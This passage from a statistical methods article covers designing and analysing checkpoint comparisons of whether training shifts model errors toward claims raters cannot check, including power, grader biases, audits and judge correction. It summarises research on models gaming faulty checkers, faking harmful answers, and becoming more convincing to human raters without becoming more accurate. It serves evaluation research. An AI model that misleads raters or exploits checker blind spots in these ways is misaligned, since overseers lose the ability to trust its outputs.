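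The same calculation works for checkpoints on the log scale. The average of the two log rate ratios measures overall improvement, and their difference measures skew. The variance of the average is a quarter of the variance of the difference. In the invented dataset the average is −0.57 and the difference is 0.69, so detecting the skew takes only 2.7 times as much data as detecting the improvement. The factor is this small because the invented skew is large. With the same average improvement but a ratio of rate ratios of 1.25, it would be 26.

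The number of claims needed also depends on the choice of scale. For 80% power at the invented rates, a test of the ratio needs about 760 claims per cell, while a test of the difference in differences needs about 8,300. With the actual 2,000 per cell, the test for a 2-point difference in differences had only 28% power, so its p-value of 0.17 is not surprising.

### More prompts or more outputs per prompt?

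Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ between two models' average scores:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same prompt repeatedly, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of outputs per prompt. In one example, repeated answers don't vary, ω² is 1/9 and δ is 3 percentage points. The comparison then needs 969 prompts.

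Another example has 198 prompts, the same ω² and a variance of 1/6 for repeated answers. Taking ten outputs per prompt instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Taking even more outputs could not reduce it below about 6.6 points, because ω² does not shrink. If each model instead gave one output for each of 1,980 prompts, the detectable difference would be about 4.2 points with the same total number of outputs. If labelling is the main cost, new prompts are a better use of the budget than repeated outputs.

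Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary), because this changes the behaviour under study. It can also increase the differences between prompts. In one hypothetical true-or-false test, removing all randomness from the replies triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4.

To apply the formula to skew, the analyst replaces the difference between the two scores on each prompt with the difference in differences. Suppose the true difference in differences averages 2 points in the invented setting and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The analyst then needs about 1,860 prompts if each checkpoint produces one output per prompt. Five outputs per prompt reduce this to about 530 prompts, but each checkpoint has to produce 2,640 outputs, all of which need labels. Repeated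 outputs are mainly worthwhile when suitable prompts are scarce.

The variances have to come from earlier data or a pilot with several outputs per prompt. Miller gives a version of the formula with clustered variances for groups of prompts that share a document. Ready-made tools are less helpful for skew. Chandrahas's software calculates power for a difference in accuracy between two models, with an option for questions that are difficult for both, but it does not cover an interaction.

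### Power by simulation

Formulas become awkward with unequal numbers of claims and several random effects. The alternative is to simulate the whole study many times and count how often it succeeds, the approach that MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* uses for interactions in general. *Interaction analyses* (2019) points out that such a simulation needs values for the main effects as well as the interaction. For a mixed model of two checkpoints, the steps are:

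1. Fix a design: the number of prompts, outputs per prompt, and claims of each class per output.
2. Take the coefficients β₀, β₁ and β₂ from a pilot, and set β₃ to the smallest skew that would matter, such as log 1.5.
3. Choose standard deviations for the random effects, including the random slope for skew. A small pilot estimates these poorly, so it is wise to try several values.
4. Draw random effects for each prompt, calculate the four error probabilities, and draw each claim as right or wrong.
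5. Analyse the simulated data exactly as planned, including the planned response if the model fails to converge. Record the estimate of β₃ and whether the test rejects the null hypothesis.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times. The power is the proportion of repetitions in which the test rejects in the right direction.
7. Repeat everything with β₃ = 0 to check the false-positive rate, then change the number of prompts until the power is high enough.

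A thousand repetitions estimate a power of 80% with a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 4 points for a hundred.

A common mistake in step 2 is to convert average error rates directly into log-odds, although the coefficients describe a typical prompt. If the random intercept has a standard deviation of 2, an intercept of −2.20 makes about 20% of A's checkable claims wrong, not 10%. The simulated study would then contain too many errors and overstate the power. Before running the full simulation, the analyst should check that the simulated error rates match the pilot's.

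A rough calculation is another way to check a power simulation. With strong clustering within classes, the log of the ratio of odds ratios in the invented dataset had a standard error of 0.24. At that standard error, the power to detect a ratio of 1.5 is about 39%, and 80% power would require roughly 1,100 prompts instead of 400. A simulation with similar assumptions should give similar numbers, and a large disagreement usually means the code contains an error.

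### Choosing prompts that produce errors

If most prompts produce no errors, an analyst can use an automatic grader or an older model's mistakes to divide the prompts into those more likely and those less likely to produce errors, and sample more heavily from the first group. The analyst then weights each sampled prompt by the inverse of its probability of selection so that the results still describe the original set.

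Sampling more claims from high-error prompts raises the error count more than it raises precision. Suppose that B's checkable error rate is 12% on a fifth of the prompts and 2% on the rest, which averages to 4%. A random sample of 2,000 claims contains about 80 errors. Taking half the claims from each group gives about 140 errors. But after weighting, the estimated error rate is only as precise as one from a random sample with 91 errors, because the few errors from the low-error group carry large weights. Even the best split, with 38% of claims from the high-error group, reduces the variance by only 17% compared with random sampling.

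A screen that better separates error-prone prompts from the rest helps more. If 10% of prompts had an error rate of 31% and the other 90% had a rate of 1%, the best split of the sample between the two groups would cut the variance by about half.

The analyst should not select prompts using the same outputs that will be analyzed. If the study includes prompts because checkpoint A made an error on them, A's measured error rate will be too high, and checkpoint B will seem to have improved even if the two are equally good. If the selection step also detects checkable errors more reliably than uncheckable ones, B's apparent improvement will be larger for checkable errors and will look like skew. Selecting prompts with a separate set of outputs avoids both problems.

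Without the weights, the comparison instead measures how errors shifted on difficult prompts. Error rates are higher on those prompts, and at high rates a uniform fall in log-odds looks more skewed on the ratio scale.

### When the training run is the unit

The conclusions so far are about two particular saved models, which is enough for a company that wants to know whether checkpoint B is safe to use. But the claim that training on human ratings shifts errors towards hard-to-check claims is about a method. The same method can produce a different model each time, because chance affects the order of the training examples and sometimes the initial parameters. Developers control these random choices with a number called a *seed*.

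In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model from the procedure that created it. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different seeds. In a test of how models connect pronouns with occupations, accuracy was similar across runs (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but a measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. An average score can therefore be stable while the pattern of errors changes from run to run.

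Sellam and colleagues also proposed the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which resamples training runs and test examples together. For two versions of the same run, such as before and after further training, each draw uses the same runs for both versions. Ignoring the variation from either runs or test examples can make a result look too certain. When Sellam and colleagues compared two methods of reducing gender bias, the p-value was 0.132 with both sources of variation included, 0.053 with only the test examples, and 0.005 with only the runs.

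*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) is closer to the problem of skew because it compares speech recognition error rates between groups. It reports an experiment in which a speech model was adapted six times with the same data and different seeds. For the ethnic group with the highest error rate, the six results spanned 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval, calculated from the recordings in one run, was only 1.76 points wide.

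Ginjala and colleagues measured the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among groups of speakers with different accents. Increasing the number of test recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the interval for this ratio nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between runs barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. Most of that variation followed overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94, whereas a related measure of inequality by ethnicity varied mostly independently of accuracy. The variation became smaller when they roughly doubled and diversified the training data.

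Other recent results range from large seed effects to no detectable ones. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three otherwise identical runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Kaplan fine-tuned models twice on the same data and found that their behaviour agreed within the margins of error. Researchers therefore have to estimate the variation between runs for each setting, and an estimate from only a few runs is imprecise. Ginjala and colleagues describe their calculations of the required number of runs as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

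For a conclusion about a method, each run contributes one number, the log of its ratio of rate ratios. Suppose the true value of this log varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each run's estimate has the invented dataset's standard error of 0.152. Detecting an average ratio of 1.5 with a t-test then takes about eight runs. Labeling unlimited claims in every run would reduce this only to about seven.

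A permutation test needs at least six runs to reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level. With five runs, each measured before and after training, there are 32 ways to assign signs to the five log ratios. Even if all five skew in the same direction, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. With six runs, the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. A t-test can reach significance with fewer runs, but it assumes the log ratios are normally distributed, which five values can't confirm.

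Few developers repeat expensive training this often. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of pretraining methods at this scale rarely use independent seeds, citing two studies of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. It uses three runs per method for most of its own comparisons.

### A comparison with very little power

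*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) shows how little a few checkpoints can establish. The paper studies what it calls faking, in which models respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but are deliberately wrong. To see whether preference training causes faking, it compares checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, with checkpoints after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

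The text mentions six checkpoints, but the results list ten, an SFT and a DPO version of each of five models. On average, the SFT versions faked in 3.0% of cases and the DPO versions in 2.6%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.44 from a rank test and finds no evidence that preference training consistently increases faking.

That wording is accurate, but the comparison had little chance of producing such evidence. Two of the five models never faked at either stage. The rates of the other three changed by +7.4, −2.2 and −7.2 points. A sign-flip test uses only those three changes, so even if all of them had pointed the same way, the p-value would have been 2/8, or 0.25. A t-based 95% interval for the average change runs from about −7 to +6 points, so the data are compatible with preference training eliminating faking or tripling its rate. The models also come from only two families, so they may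 not be five independent cases.

### How to read a non-significant result

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that errors didn't shift, so the analyst should report which shifts the confidence interval rules out. For example, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports the largest improvement that each 95% interval allows for its negative result.

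To claim that there is practically no skew, the analyst needs an *equivalence test*. The analyst chooses in advance a range of ratios that represent a skew too small to matter, for example from 0.8 to 1.25. If the 90% interval for the ratio lies entirely within that range, the analyst can reject any larger skew at the 5% level. The interval is 90% because the method tests each end of the range separately at 5%.

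Suppose a study with the invented dataset's standard error of 0.152 found a ratio of 1.05. The 90% interval would run from 0.82 to 1.35, so the study would establish neither skew nor its absence. With equal cells and a true ratio of 1, a study would need about 688 errors per cell for an 80% chance of passing this equivalence test, slightly more than the 631 needed to detect a ratio of 1.25.

Kaplan's study of changes in models' behaviour measured, among other traits, how often a model declined opportunities to expand its own resources or influence, before and after fine-tuning on medical advice. When three quarters of that advice was subtly harmful, the rate stayed within 3 points of the rate after fine-tuning on correct advice. Kaplan had planned to treat differences under 5 points as "no effect" but states that this bound was not fixed before the measurements, which weakens the equivalence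 claim. The model had also reasoned step by step before answering. With this reasoning switched off, the model trained on the partly harmful advice scored 30 points lower than the one trained on correct advice. An equivalence result for checkpoints likewise applies only to the prompts and settings that the analyst tested.

Another check is to compare a checkpoint with itself. Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets was zero. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. For skew, the analyst can collect two outputs from A for every prompt and treat the second set as B's. The ratio of rate ratios should then be close to 1. If many comparisons like this reject too often, the standard errors are too small or the conditions differed between the two sets. Kaplan found, for example,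 that results from the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

A test that never finds a difference would pass this check, so the analyst also needs a *positive control*, a known shift that the study should detect. Kaplan created one by fine-tuning models on training sets in which 0% to 100% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning on, models trained on the fully harmful set declined such opportunities 12 points less often than models trained on correct advice (interval 8 to 17).

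To check for skew, the analyst can plant a shift in the text. If experts have found errors in A's outputs, correcting a random fifth of the checkable ones in a copy produces a ratio of rate ratios of 1.25, and correcting half produces a ratio of 2. New labellers then mark the original and the copy without knowing which is which. Because the rest of the text is identical, most of the sampling noise cancels. If the new labels show a ratio of only 1.3 when the true one is 2, much of the shift is being lost in labelling. This control uses only known errors, so it can't show how the study would treat errors that every expert misses.

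## What if the labels are least reliable where checking is hardest?

The tests assume the reference labels are correct, but *graders* (the experts or programs that supply the labels) may also make more mistakes on hard-to-check claims.

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes in one class at one checkpoint. The *detection rate* d is the proportion of wrong claims that the grader marks as wrong, and the *false-flag rate* f is the proportion of right claims that the grader marks as wrong. If the true error rate is e, the recorded rate is on average

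d·e + f·(1 − e)

Poor labels do not always distort the comparison. The effect depends on whether d and f change between checkpoints.

### Three sets of faulty labels

The table shows the errors that graders would record in three invented situations, each with 2,000 claims per class and checkpoint:

| Fault in the labels | A: checkable | A: hard-to-check | B: checkable | B: hard-to-check | True ratio of rate ratios | Recorded ratio |
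|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same blind spots at A and B | 180 | 200 | 72 | 160 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Subtler errors at B | 180 | 200 | 72 | 80 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| False flags | 200 | 560 | 100 | 380 | 1.0 | 1.36 |

If graders find 90% of checkable errors and 50% of hard-to-check ones at both checkpoints, the measured hard-to-check shares are 52.6% and 69.0% instead of 66.7% and 80%. The ratio of rate ratios is still 2.0, because it divides B's rate by A's within each class and the detection rate cancels. Detection rates can therefore differ between classes without biasing this ratio, as long as each class's rate is the same at both checkpoints. The missed errors do reduce precision, raising the standard error on the log scale from 0.145 to 0.169. The detection rates don't cancel in the difference in differences, which comes out at +3.4 points instead of +2.

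Now suppose that B's hard-to-check errors are subtler than A's, so graders find only 25% of them. The recorded hard-to-check rate falls from 10% to 4%, the same 60% fall as for checkable claims, and the skew disappears. The general rule, if there are no false flags, is

recorded ratio = true ratio × (change in hard-to-check detection) / (change in checkable detection)

where each change is B's detection rate divided by A's. A larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. This is also the fault to expect if the argument about ratings is right and graders overlook the same things as raters, because training would then have left the errors that graders find hardest to see.

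The false-flag example starts from different true rates. The easy-to-check rate halves from 10% to 5% and the hard-to-check rate from 20% to 10%, so there is no skew. Graders find every error but also flag 10% of the correct hard-to-check claims. The recorded hard-to-check rate therefore falls only from 28% to 19%, which gives a ratio of 1.36 with a p-value of about 0.02. False flags do not become rarer as the model improves, so they keep the recorded rate high and make the improvement look smaller. This distortion grows as B improves. If both true rates had fallen by 90%, the recorded ratio would be 4.2. If they had halved but the false-flag rate were 1%, the ratio would be only 1.05.

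### Assign the classes before grading

Mislabeling a random 20% of each class, regardless of which claims are wrong or which checkpoint produced them, lowers the ratio in the invented dataset from 2.0 to about 1.4. In a balanced dataset like this one, such mistakes shrink a real skew but do not create one when both error rates have fallen by the same proportion.

The risk is greater when the grader knows both the verdict and the checkpoint. Suppose a grader who expects B's errors to be subtle finds 80 checkable errors in B's outputs and relabels eight of them as hard to check, but nobody reconsiders the correct claims of the same type. Relabeling those eight errors raises the ratio from 2.0 to about 2.3. Claims should therefore be classified before they are graded, without knowledge of which checkpoint produced them.

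Labeling an error hard-to-check because raters missed it makes the test circular. Suppose A and B make exactly the same errors, 200 in checkable claims and 400 in hard-to-check ones. Raters miss 10% of A's errors in checkable claims and 50% of those in hard-to-check claims, or 220 in all. B writes more confidently, so they miss 30% and 60% of its errors, or 300 in all. An analyst who labels every missed error hard-to-check would report that the hard-to-check share of errors rose from 37% to 50%, although the errors are the same. The rater miss rate would really rise, and Wen and colleagues measured that rate directly, but it is a different quantity from skew.

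The problem is worse if the model was also trained on the same verdicts. Suppose raters missed errors at random and training removed exactly the errors they caught. Every remaining error would count as hard to check, even though no kind of claim was harder to check than any other.

### What a grader's record can't reveal

The analysis of automatic checkers by Moya and colleagues explains why an analyst can't solve the problem of missed errors by studying the labels more closely. They call q, the share of accepted replies that are wrong, the *hacked share* and follow it through training by its log-odds,

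z = log(q/(1 − q)) = log(probability of an accepted error / probability of a correct reply)

which rises whenever accepted errors grow by a larger factor than correct replies. Two mechanisms drive it. One is that the changes that make correct replies more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct replies, or may do the opposite. The other always pushes towards accepted errors, and more strongly the larger their share already is, because they contribute to the reward in proportion to that share.

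The hacked share does not measure skew. If raters accept 10% of the checkable errors and 50% of the hard-to-check ones in the invented dataset, 220 of A's 3,620 accepted claims are wrong, compared with 168 of B's 3,768. The hacked share falls from 6.1% to 4.5%, and z falls by 0.33, while the ratio of rate ratios is 2.0. Calculating either measure requires knowing which accepted claims are wrong.

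The checker's record doesn't show which accepted replies are wrong. The proof uses two hypothetical training runs with the same starting model, checker and random choices. In one, every accepted reply is correct, while in the other some are wrong. Both runs draw the same prompt, produce the same reply, receive the same reward and make the same update, so their records stay identical at every step. A program that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. Even if the program is told that some accepted replies are wrong, its verdict on any accepted reply has at least a 50% chance of being wrong for some possible combination of correct and wrong replies.

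The same reasoning applies to graders, although the paper doesn't discuss them. If a grader passes 1,920 of B's hard-to-check claims, the labels are the same whether none of those claims is wrong or 240 are. More verdicts from the same grader can't distinguish the two situations, but outside knowledge can. The paper notes that its limits no longer apply if what is known about a task rules out the alternatives.

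Moya and colleagues use *audits*, which reveal the true verdict on some accepted replies, to correct the training itself. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of replies to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all replies were correct. Auditing every accepted reply raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The theory assumes that the checker accepts every correct reply, so it covers missed errors but not false flags.

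### Detection can change as the model changes

The reassuring example with the same blind spots assumes that the detection rate stays constant, which it would if the checker's mistakes were random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a checker's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is right, so their rates stay constant during training. Systematic errors depend on features of the prompt or answer, and the model may learn to produce those features.

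To show the difference, they trained two models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty checkers. One accepted any answer within a certain percentage of the true sum. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so its detection rate had dropped almost to zero. Narrowing the tolerance to one side of the true sum reduced the checker's initial error rate but led to worse final performance. The detection rate at checkpoint A can therefore be a poor guide to the rate at checkpoint B.

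In that experiment, the faulty checker also supplied the reward. Graders who played no part in training should be safer to rely on, but only to the extent that they catch errors the raters miss.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors. In one, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If detection of hard-to-check errors fell that much from A to B while detection of checkable errors stayed the same, a true ratio of 2.0 would appear as 0.5. The same checker also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. This pattern produces the false skew in the third row of the table.

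The evidence is mixed. Accepted errors did not increase during Zhang's experiment with weak code tests. In another study from the survey, the share of newly credited items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% under a weak medical judge but showed no such trend under a strong one. Gupta and Joshi present the shift in errors as a hypothesis for checkers that have reference answers, because the fall from 68% to 17% was observed outside training and with a different kind of checker. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, which here means at A and B.

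Human graders also differ in how harshly they score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 15 people's scores for summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Some people were consistently harsher than others, and the same person's harshness varied between sources, though many of the estimates of that variation came from small samples. When a statistical model included a severity term for each person, two language models trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking, ahead of the system with the best raw average.

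An analyst can add a similar term for each grader's severity to the mixed-effects model. This requires several graders to label the same outputs and each grader to work on both checkpoints. But the severity term only compares graders with one another, so it cannot reveal an error that all of them miss.

### Expert audits in all four cells

The most direct remedy is to have better-informed experts recheck a random sample of claims from each combination of class and checkpoint. In the example where errors are subtler at B and the recorded ratio is 1.0, the experts recheck 200 of the claims that graders passed in each combination, 800 in total. They should find about 25 errors among B's hard-to-check claims. Each rechecked claim in that group represents 1,920/200 = 9.6 passed claims, so the estimate is 25 × 9.6 = 240 missed errors. Adding the 80 recorded errors gives 320.

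Doing the same in every cell brings the estimated ratio back to 2.0. If the claims are independent, its standard error is about 0.25 on the log scale, which gives an interval from about 1.2 to 3.3. These figures are rough because the audit of B's checkable claims will typically find no errors or only one. The calculation also assumes that every flagged claim is wrong, so the experts should check a sample of those too.

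The experts do not have to find every missed error, but the share they find must not be lower at B than at A. If they found only 80% of the missed hard-to-check errors at both checkpoints, the ratio would still be 1.9.

Moya and colleagues also propose weighting by the inverse of the selection probability to estimate their correction from partial audits. They point out that the probabilities must be known and above zero for every accepted reply, and that very small probabilities give large weights and noisy estimates. The requirement that every probability be above zero rules out auditing only the claims that look suspicious.

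Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested ways of choosing which outputs people should label when all of them have automatic scores. One simple method groups the outputs by score, samples from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels with weights for group size. With ten groups, the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in the main comparisons.

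Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped more, but it could backfire when the scores were confident but human verdicts varied. Subtle errors at B would be such a case. Using early labels to choose where to sample next also made some intervals too narrow, with nominal 95% intervals containing the true value 88.09% to 93.54% of the time. For a test of skew, fixing the audit sizes in advance is probably safer.

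### Planted errors and pairs of graders

Audits are slow if experts need an hour per claim. A faster way to estimate detection rates is to plant known errors in both checkpoints' outputs and count how many the graders find. Dividing each cell's recorded errors by its detection rate then estimates the true number, again assuming no false flags.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied the same principle to four programs that check mathematical answers. Xin rewrote some correct answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake, and made others wrong, so any acceptance was too. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Their mistakes were systematic. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of one program's relevant failures, and another program accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the true value was 10,000 or more,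 but none when it was smaller.

Xin also separately counted cases where a program returned no verdict, because a program that crashes on a wrong answer has not detected it. Graders should likewise have a "cannot tell" option, which they will probably use more often for hard-to-check claims. Those responses lower the detection rate if counted as "right" and create false flags if counted as "wrong".

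Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. If graders found 50% of the errors planted in B's hard-to-check claims but only 25% of B's own errors, the corrected count would be 160 instead of 320 and the ratio would stay at 1.0. Recchia and colleagues produced some of their flawed solutions by asking models to introduce errors, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. This is more realistic than making random edits, but it doesn't show that the planted errors match B's. The researchers also stress that a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, so a grader should get credit only for identifying the planted error.

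Another option is to have two graders label every claim independently and use their overlap to estimate what both missed. Ecologists count animals this way, by seeing how many from a first catch turn up in a second. If the graders find n₁ and n₂ real errors and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose each grader finds 80 of B's 320 hard-to-check errors, with 20 in common. The formula gives 80 × 80/20 = 320, although the graders found only 140 different errors between them.

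The formula assumes that one grader finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. This is least plausible for subtle errors. If each grader finds half of 160 moderately difficult errors and neither can find another 160 harder ones, they again find 80 each, but 40 are the same. The estimate is then 160 instead of 320, and the skew remains hidden. Using several language models as graders may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Graders with different methods, such as one who searches the literature and one who repeats the calculations, are more likely to miss different errors.

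### Correcting labels from a model

When a language model does most of the grading, a small set of expert labels can correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from disease screening. In terms of error rates it is

e = (recorded rate − f)/(d − f)

with d and f estimated from claims that both the model and the experts have judged. In the false-flag example, f is 0.1 and d is 1, so the recorded 28% and 19% become 20% and 10%, and the false skew disappears.

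Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both d and f. For a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones, they find that about 200 expert labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited model-graded answers. That is too wide to detect most of the differences in the invented dataset. They also propose a small pilot, for instance with ten right and ten wrong answers, to decide which kind should get more of the remaining labels.

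Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the expert-labelled answers have a different mix of right and wrong from the rest, provided that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Subtler errors at B violate that condition. Applying A's detection rate of 50% to B would turn the 80 recorded errors into an estimate of 160, half the true number.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which shared correction factors reversed a comparison. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. When both models shared one set of expert labels, the corrected estimate of this difference was −33.0 points, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The judge was much worse at assessing the first model, for which d − f (*Youden's J*) was 0.09, compared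 with 0.38 for the other. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

Because the formula divides by J, any mismatch between the models has a larger effect when J is small. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A comparison of checkpoints needs four values of J, one per cell. The shared correction can mislead even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction gave a clearly negative result.

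A method called *prediction-powered inference* behaves better with a poor judge. For each cell, the estimate is

expert error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's error rate on all claims − judge's error rate in the sample)

where λ is the weight given to the judge, chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge's labels say little about the truth, λ approaches zero and only the expert labels count. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the correction separately within groups, which helps when the judge's accuracy differs between them. The four cells are natural groups for testing skew.

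The variance reduction is smallest for hard-to-check claims, where it would be most useful. With no false flags and the detection rates from the example with subtler errors, the best λ cuts an audit's sampling variance by 89% for A's checkable claims but by only 22% for B's hard-to-check claims. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method found the correct direction of the difference when each model had separate expert labels, but its estimate of +14.9 points was too high and the interval excluded the true value.

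### How large must the labelling problem be?

If no remedy is affordable, the analyst can calculate how far detection would have to change to overturn the result. The table below assumes that graders find 50% of A's hard-to-check errors, that detection of checkable errors is equal at both checkpoints, and that there are no false flags:

| Detection of B's hard-to-check errors | True ratio if the recorded ratio is 2.0 (95% interval) | True ratio if the recorded ratio is 1.0 |
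|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 (2.9 to 5.6) | 2.0 |
| 40% | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.5) | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.8) | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.3) | 0.83 |
| 75% | 1.3 (0.96 to 1.9) | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4) | 0.50 |

The intervals use the counts from the example with the same blind spots and treat the detection rates as known. Only the ratio of the two detection rates matters, so a fall from 80% to 40% has the same effect as one from 50% to 25%.

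A recorded ratio of 2.0 stops being significant once graders find about 72% of B's hard-to-check errors, compared with 50% of A's. B's errors could be that much easier to spot if B writes more clearly or shows more of its work. If B's errors are subtler than A's, the true skew is larger than the recorded one. A much smaller difference in detection can make a recorded ratio of 1.0 misleading. If graders find 50% of A's hard-to-check errors but only 40% of B's, a true ratio of 1.25 is recorded as 1.0.

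A positive result is more vulnerable to false flags. In the same example, the recorded hard-to-check rates are 10% at A and 8% at B. If graders wrongly flag 5% of correct hard-to-check claims at both checkpoints, the true ratio is 1.5. If they wrongly flag 6.7%, it is 1.0. False flags are all among the 612 claims that graders marked as wrong, so experts can check every one of those claims for less than the 800-claim audit costs.

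## What have comparisons of real checkpoints found?

Researchers who compare models before and after training have rarely reported separate error rates for claims that raters can and can't check. Most studies measure something related, such as how often raters miss errors, how errors vary with difficulty, or how many programs pass visible tests but fail hidden ones. All of these quantities depend on other factors as well as skew.

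### Human raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran the main study with human raters in 2024, using models that are now old. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. A coding model of the same size solved programming problems.

They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was specific to the task and imitated earlier judgements of answers and arguments. The other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, not on ratings. They used two tests because a pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

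Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. No one knew which checkpoint had produced an output, and no one saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Rater miss rate, before and after | Evaluation error, before and after | p-value for evaluation error |
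|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 0.003 |
| Reading, general | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 0.049 |

The *rater miss rate* is the proportion of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Evaluation error is the proportion of all outputs that they misjudged. The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although accuracy barely changed.

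Wen and colleagues sampled 200 questions, half that both checkpoints got right and half that both got wrong, and added 50 that only one checkpoint got right. For accuracy, approval and evaluation error, they reweighted the questions to match the original distribution. They calculated the miss rate only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong, which leaves roughly 100 per setting. If each question gave one independent judgement per checkpoint, the 95% interval would be about 11 to 38 points for the rise of 24.1 points and about 5 to 32 for the programming rise of 18.3.

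The p-values come from paired t-tests comparing each person's evaluation error on the two checkpoints' outputs. Evaluation error was higher after training for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming. These tests do not directly measure the change in the miss rate. An evaluator who approved everything would miss every error, but their evaluation error would equal the checkpoint's error rate. With the general reward, the miss rate rose by 23.5 points, while evaluation error rose by 7.4.

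A mixed model could test the miss rate itself. Fitted to the wrong outputs only, it would be

`missed ~ B + (1 + B | evaluator) + (1 | question)`

Evaluators and questions are crossed, because each evaluator judges many questions and different evaluators judge the two outputs for one question. The model separates the effect of a lenient evaluator from that of a question whose errors are hard to spot, and its conclusions apply to new evaluators and questions. In the t-test, an evaluator who happened to receive harder questions for B would seem to have got worse. Replacing `B` with `B * H`, including in the evaluator's slope, would test whether B's errors became more convincing in one class than in the other.

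Wen and colleagues also trained control models with a reward for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. They had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and the miss rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, and not just the additional training, contributed to the larger rise. In the reading task, however, the control reward did not depend on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing. Evaluators often chose "unsure", which did not count as approval. The low miss rate may therefore reflect weaker arguments rather than more obvious errors.

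### Why the miss rate can rise without skew

Suppose raters miss 20% of checkable errors and 80% of hard-to-check ones at both checkpoints. In the invented dataset, they would miss 40 + 320 = 360 of checkpoint A's 600 errors (60%) and 16 + 256 = 272 of checkpoint B's 400 errors (68%). The overall miss rate would therefore rise by only 8 percentage points, even though the ratio of rate ratios is 2.0.

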